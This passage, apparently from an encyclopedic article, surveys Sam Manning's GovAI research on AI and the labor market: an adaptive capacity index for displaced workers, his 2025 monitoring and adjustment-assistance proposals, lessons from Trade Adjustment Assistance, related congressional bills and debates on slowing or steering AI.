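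The index averages across the workers in an occupation, so the last section's two bookkeepers, one aged 35 with savings and one aged 60 without, would get the same score here too. Manning and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Describing the typical worker in an occupation is better than describing only the tasks, but it can't identify the individuals who need help. For small occupations, even the description of the typical worker is uncertain, because they accepted as few as 15 survey respondents.

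The index is probably least reliable in the case that worries people most, where AI displaces workers in many related occupations at once. Its evidence comes mostly from local events such as plant closures, after which similar jobs still existed elsewhere. A secretary's skills carry over well to other office work, but that work is exposed to AI too. The transferability formula accounts for this only as far as official employment projections do. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge the problem and add that if many displaced clerks moved into child care, they could make that occupation more vulnerable, despite its low exposure.

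Lund and colleagues consider the two measures together more useful to policymakers than exposure alone, although the combination still relies on the 2023 scores they criticize. The age of the scores matters less in this study because the cut-off is relative, so a general rise in what AI can do would leave the same occupations in the top quarter. But if the order of occupations changed, the vulnerable group could change too.

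### Young workers

The clearest signs of change so far are among young workers, although the index counts an older workforce as a weakness. Brookings' evidence review, *Research on AI and the labor market*, describes a 2025 study of payroll records by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They found that employment of young workers fell more in occupations with higher AI exposure, while exposure made little difference for older workers. The later study by Dominski and colleagues found a similar pattern among workers under 30.

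Researchers still dispute whether AI is the cause. The review cites Iscenko and Millet, who found that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and thought rising interest rates were a better explanation. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found that unemployment rose less in exposed occupations than in others. According to the review, the evidence is inconclusive. More recently, Marginal Revolution's *More optimistic results on AI and job markets* (2026) quoted Jon Hartley, a co-author of a new paper on the subject, as finding that "substantial aggregate labor-market disruption is not yet visible". This finding is compatible with a decline among young workers, because they are a small part of the workforce.

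Even if the decline is real, it does not directly contradict the index, because the payroll study concerns where jobs are disappearing and the index concerns what happens to people who lose them. Manning and Aguirre define displacement as losing a job, so a graduate whom nobody hires hasn't been displaced. The index therefore leaves out the people an occupation turns away when it stops hiring beginners, yet a young workforce improves that occupation's score.

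The case for treating age as a weakness is also less settled than the baseline index implies. In the research that Papanikolaou summarizes, technologies that replaced labor reduced earnings at all ages, and only those that complemented it hurt older workers more. Manning and Aguirre cite a recent finding that the costs of displacement are highest for the youngest and oldest workers. They also note that small losses early in a career can add up. If pay is otherwise constant, a 25-year-old who earns 5 percent less for 40 years loses two years' salary, while a 60-year-old who earns 20 percent less for five years loses one.

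Manning and Aguirre used the share of workers over 55 because there is more research on older workers, and they tested versions that also include the share under 25. The general pattern held, as one might expect when age makes up only a quarter of the index. The decline that Dominski and colleagues found came mainly from office and customer service work, which overlaps with the jobs Manning and Aguirre call vulnerable. The index may therefore identify some of the right occupations but miss the workers affected first.

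## Policy proposals, other publications and current role

In March 2025, Manning submitted *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* (2025) in response to the Trump administration's request for comments on its AI Action Plan, a national AI strategy. The submission used early results from the adaptive capacity study, whose working paper came out ten months later. The views were Manning's own, not GovAI's.

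Some AI developers expected AI agents to be able to replace people in cognitive jobs within two or three years. Nobody could confidently predict which workers would lose out, or when, so Manning wanted the government to watch the labor market closely and prepare support that it could expand quickly. Another reason was political, as he thought AI progress would lose public support if workers saw it as a threat to their interests. In a January 2025 survey, 32 percent of Americans were worried that automation would eventually take their own job.

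### The 2025 proposals

Most of the monitoring proposals would fill gaps in existing data. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey collects answers from tens of thousands of firms every two weeks, and it included extra questions on AI from September 2023 to February 2024. Manning asked the White House budget office to approve a new set of questions on firms' use of AI and its effect on hiring. Another proposal would have AI companies publish anonymized data on how customers use their models, including heavy use through software connections, where much business automation happens.

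Manning proposed that the Bureau of Labor Statistics publish quarterly figures on moves between occupations, not only between industries. If a hospital's bookkeeper becomes its receptionist, industry figures miss the change. He also wanted researchers to get faster access to confidential Census data, which required months of paperwork and sometimes travel to a secure site.

Another proposal was to track AI adoption, hiring and job losses in the most vulnerable occupations, partly to check whether the predictions about them were right. This would help test the adaptive capacity index, which has not yet been tested this way.

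To build adaptive capacity, Manning suggested teaching AI skills in schools, widening access to AI tools, and bringing officials, companies and academics together to plan responses to different scenarios. The most ambitious idea was an automation adjustment assistance program for workers in high-risk occupations. It was modeled partly on Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) and could grow as the data showed more disruption. Manning asked the Department of Labor only to explore the program, and did not specify the benefits, the cost or the level of disruption that would trigger an expansion.

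### How Trade Adjustment Assistance worked

Manning described TAA as help for workers affected by trade with China, but Congress created the program in 1962, when President Kennedy wanted to cut tariffs, according to Leibenluft (2026) in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*. Workers had to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss. Those who did could get up to 75 percent of their old wage for a year, counting unemployment insurance, and another 26 weeks of payments if they were in training. The training was free, and they could apply for money to move.

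In the program's first six-plus years, officials approved none of the 26 applications they received. Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration was stricter, and the approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in 1981 and 1982. Service workers became eligible only in 2009. Congress let the program lapse in 2022, so it now serves only people approved before then.

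Later versions included wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who take a lower-paid job. Workers aged 50 or over could receive half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000. The new job could pay no more than $50,000, according to The Century Foundation, a US think tank. An office clerk whose pay fell from $44,000 to $36,000 would get $4,000 a year. A financial analyst whose pay fell from $120,000 to $80,000 would get nothing, because the new salary would be above the $50,000 limit.

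### What the evaluations imply for an AI version

Manning cited two evaluations, both favorable. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, Hyman (2022) compared similar workers whose applications were handled by lenient or strict government investigators. Some investigators approved far more applications than others, and which one handled a case was close to random. In data on 300,000 workers, approval raised total earnings over ten years by $50,000. Hyman attributes the sustained gains to training, not to the extra unemployment payments. The annual gain had disappeared by the tenth year.

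In the other evaluation, *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) compared people just above and just below the age limit of 50. NBER's 2024 summary, which has the same title, reports that eligibility made people 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. Eligible people earned about $18,000 (26 percent) more over four years, mainly because they went back to work sooner. By the end of that period, the two groups were equally likely to be employed. The researchers estimate that extra taxes and lower unemployment payments more than covered the program's cost.

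Older evaluations were less favorable. The best known, which the research firm Mathematica published in 2012, estimated that TAA cost society a net $53,802 per participant, because people lost so much income while they trained. The study followed participants for only four years, during a deep recession, and compared them with unemployed people who may have differed in ways the researchers could not see. Hyman's study accounts for such differences better and covers a longer period, so its favorable result is probably closer to the truth.

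TAA's larger failure was that it didn't reach most of the workers it was meant to help. Leibenluft cites an estimate that Chinese competition eliminated up to 2 million US jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, the program covered about 130,000 workers a year, or fewer than 400,000 in all, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. A program modeled on TAA could therefore get excellent evaluations and still do little for most displaced workers.

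An AI version might find it even harder to reach people. Trade statistics record imports of each product, but an employer who cuts ten clerical jobs may be using AI, losing customers or both. Manning's plan partly avoids this problem by choosing occupations in advance, so clerks would not have to prove why they lost their jobs. But who gets help then depends heavily on the list of occupations, which in the adaptive capacity study was sensitive to the exact cut-off.

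TAA's wage insurance would also need different eligibility limits. It excluded people under 50 and those who found well-paid new jobs, but AI exposure tends to rise with pay, and the clearest employment declines so far are among workers under 30. The evidence for wage insurance comes from people close to 50, so it is a weak guide to how well the insurance would work for 25-year-olds. Programs that require a job loss also cannot help graduates who have not found a first job.

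Another problem with retraining is that the new skills can become obsolete too. Tawil (2026) notes in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that this is partly why the gains from TAA training faded. Research suggests that technical and health courses raise wages while courses in sales or services probably don't, but technical jobs are among those most exposed to AI. Wage insurance seems the safer part of TAA to copy because nobody has to predict which skills employers will want, though it only helps workers who can find a new job.

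Some evidence supports Manning's political argument. Leibenluft reviews a study of the 2004 election in which Yotam Margalit found that job losses to foreign competition reduced the governing party's vote more than other job losses did, and that the effect was larger where the government had denied TAA to more of the workers who applied. If workers are promised help and then refused it, the program may lose the support it was meant to win.

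### What the government has taken up

The government has adopted more of the proposed monitoring than of the proposed support, although others made similar recommendations and it is hard to know how much Manning's influenced the outcome. The Census Bureau's survey includes its AI questions again, and by April 2026 they were the government's main measure of AI adoption, according to Tawil. They cover whether a firm uses AI or plans to, but provide little information about how or how much. The AI Action Plan also directed the Department of Labor to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub to gather more data. Some companies, including Anthropic, publish usage figures, but Tawil, citing Manning, still recommended that the department explore partnerships with AI developers and payroll firms to get more detailed figures.

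At a Senate hearing in July 2026, economist Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center supported linking businesses' survey answers to their actual hiring and wages, according to Senator Banks's office (2026). Palagashvili added in written testimony that worker surveys don't show how AI changes the tasks within a job.

The hearing concerned the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which would help with some of this. Nextgov's *AI's impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025) describes $7 million in prizes over five years for better ways to measure how far AI can automate or assist with tasks, and a separate prize competition for accurate forecasts of AI's effects on work. The measurements would be close to the automation evaluations that Manning reviewed in 2024. Chicago Policy Review's *Is AI Killing Jobs?* describes another bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which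 would make employers report every quarter how many layoffs, new hires and unfilled positions were substantially due to AI. Counting unfilled positions would be useful because it might capture the young workers missing from displacement figures.

Suchet Mittal and Manning reviewed both bills and four others in *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a GovAI policy brief from June 2026. The six bills, introduced in Congress in the year to March 2026, mostly aim to improve data and support training. Mittal and Manning question whether anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI, and whether pilots, grants and tax credits could grow fast enough in a severe disruption. They say a fuller response would probably include stronger unemployment insurance and labor policies that the government can scale up as AI's effects grow. The adjustable program that Manning proposed in 2025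 therefore still did not exist a year later, and TAA was closer to abolition.

### Slowing, steering or waiting

Manning's 2025 proposals would not slow automation or change its direction, which some critics of AI policy would want to do first. Dodwell (2026), in *AI's looming impact on jobs warrants some brakes on development*, compares AI to drugs, which companies can't sell without thorough testing, and argues that the uncertainty about AI's effects calls for globally agreed rules. The comparison works better for some harms than for job loss. A trial can measure a drug's side effects before it goes on sale, but an AI system's effect on jobs depends largely on what employers and customers do after its release. Manning's 2024 review found that researchers could not yet predict this effect reliably, so a regulator would have little to test. Such rules might still give governments more time,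 which has some value if governments use it.

Leibenluft makes a more detailed case for steering, arguing that governments should favor AI that complements workers, reduce tax incentives to replace people with machines, and strengthen workers' bargaining power so that employers look harder for alternatives to layoffs. Leibenluft bases this case on TAA's history. People who have just lost their jobs are badly placed to organize politically, and politicians whose main interest is the wider economic policy may treat them as secondary. TAA even became an excuse for avoiding trade policies that might have prevented job losses.

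This is an uncomfortable precedent for Manning, who also presents help for workers partly as a way to keep public support for AI. Steering is difficult because a tax official can't tell from a product alone whether it replaces people. Software that speeds up bookkeeping, for example, may or may not eliminate jobs, depending on demand. Strengthening workers' bargaining power doesn't require that distinction, and is probably the more practical part of the proposal.

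Leibenluft doesn't expect steering to prevent all displacement, and would keep some adjustment assistance, but disagrees with Manning's 2025 plan about who should get it. Leibenluft would make most support available to all displaced workers, whatever the cause, and add targeted help only for special harms. Otherwise the government might give a well-paid analyst who loses a job to AI much more than a low-paid worker laid off for another reason.

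This seems the better design for income support because it needs no list of occupations or proof of cause, and it could pay people sooner. Manning has moved somewhat toward it, since the 2025 proposals did not include unemployment insurance but the brief with Mittal did. Targeting makes more sense for advice and training, where a payroll clerk and a warehouse worker may need different things.

A very different group, which Tawil calls "the patient", thinks existing programs need modest improvements at most. It includes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to transform the economy over decades because they see that the systems are unreliable and companies are slow to reorganize. Factories, for instance, took more than 40 years to make full use of electricity. The group considers dramatic intervention premature and thinks better data and a few repairs to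 the safety net would be enough for now.

Tawil finds that even many people who favor patience expect some occupations, such as customer service, to shrink considerably within 15 years. Tawil therefore recommends better data and pilots of wage insurance and short training courses, which would be useful whether change comes quickly or slowly. Manning's position is similar. The main risk is that monitoring becomes a reason to put off everything else. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, which published Leibenluft's paper, argues in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) that uncertainty does not excuse failing to pass policies that could help workers today. TAA supports this point, because it helped no one until seven years after it became law.

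The argument for waiting also depends on AI improving slowly enough for governments to react. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), a more recent paper on Manning's publication list, warns that AI systems able to do AI research could build better successors and compress years of progress into months. It cites Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent five months earlier. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, attributes the warning to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and to scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, also lists the paper among his articles.

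How likely this is remains uncertain. In another GovAI paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modeled whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more computing power or human researchers. Progress kept accelerating in 49 percent of simulations. Faster research would weaken the patient group's argument that AI will long remain too unreliable for most work, and would leave less time to build a support program from nothing, though it would not by itself make employers reorganize sooner.

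### Sharing the gains and other research

Besides support for displaced workers, Manning has worked on how the gains from AI are distributed, including between countries. GovAI's report *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* starts from the concern that advanced AI could create large economic benefits that do not spread widely by default. Prominent institutions had called for countries to share these benefits, but according to GovAI, basic questions about the motives for sharing, the ways to do it and its feasibility remained unexplored.

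Manning's article *AI's Impact on Income Inequality in the US* addresses the same concern within the United States. It cites a survey in which about half of Americans thought greater use of AI would increase income inequality and polarize society. Manning's exposure research doesn't settle whether they are right, because better-paid jobs tend to be more exposed to AI, and exposure can lead to either higher pay or replacement.

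Suppose an analyst earns $120,000 and a cleaner earns $40,000, a ratio of three to one. If AI makes the analyst more productive and raises that salary to $150,000, the ratio grows to 3.75 to one. If AI makes the analyst's skills less scarce and the salary falls to $80,000, the ratio drops to two to one. But the $40,000 the firm saves may go to its owners, who are often richer than either worker, so inequality in total income could rise while wage inequality falls.

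Manning studied the effects of AI on law, a well-paid profession, in *AI-Powered Lawyering*. The paper covers two ways of improving on earlier models such as GPT-4: reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, and retrieval-augmented generation, which helps a model find relevant material to draw on. Retrieval matters in law because a court may throw out a brief that cites an invented case. Manning's other listed publications include work on export controls, the future number of frontier AI models and ways to measure how autonomously AI agents can act.

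As of November 2026, GovAI listed Manning as a senior research fellow there and a non-resident senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation.
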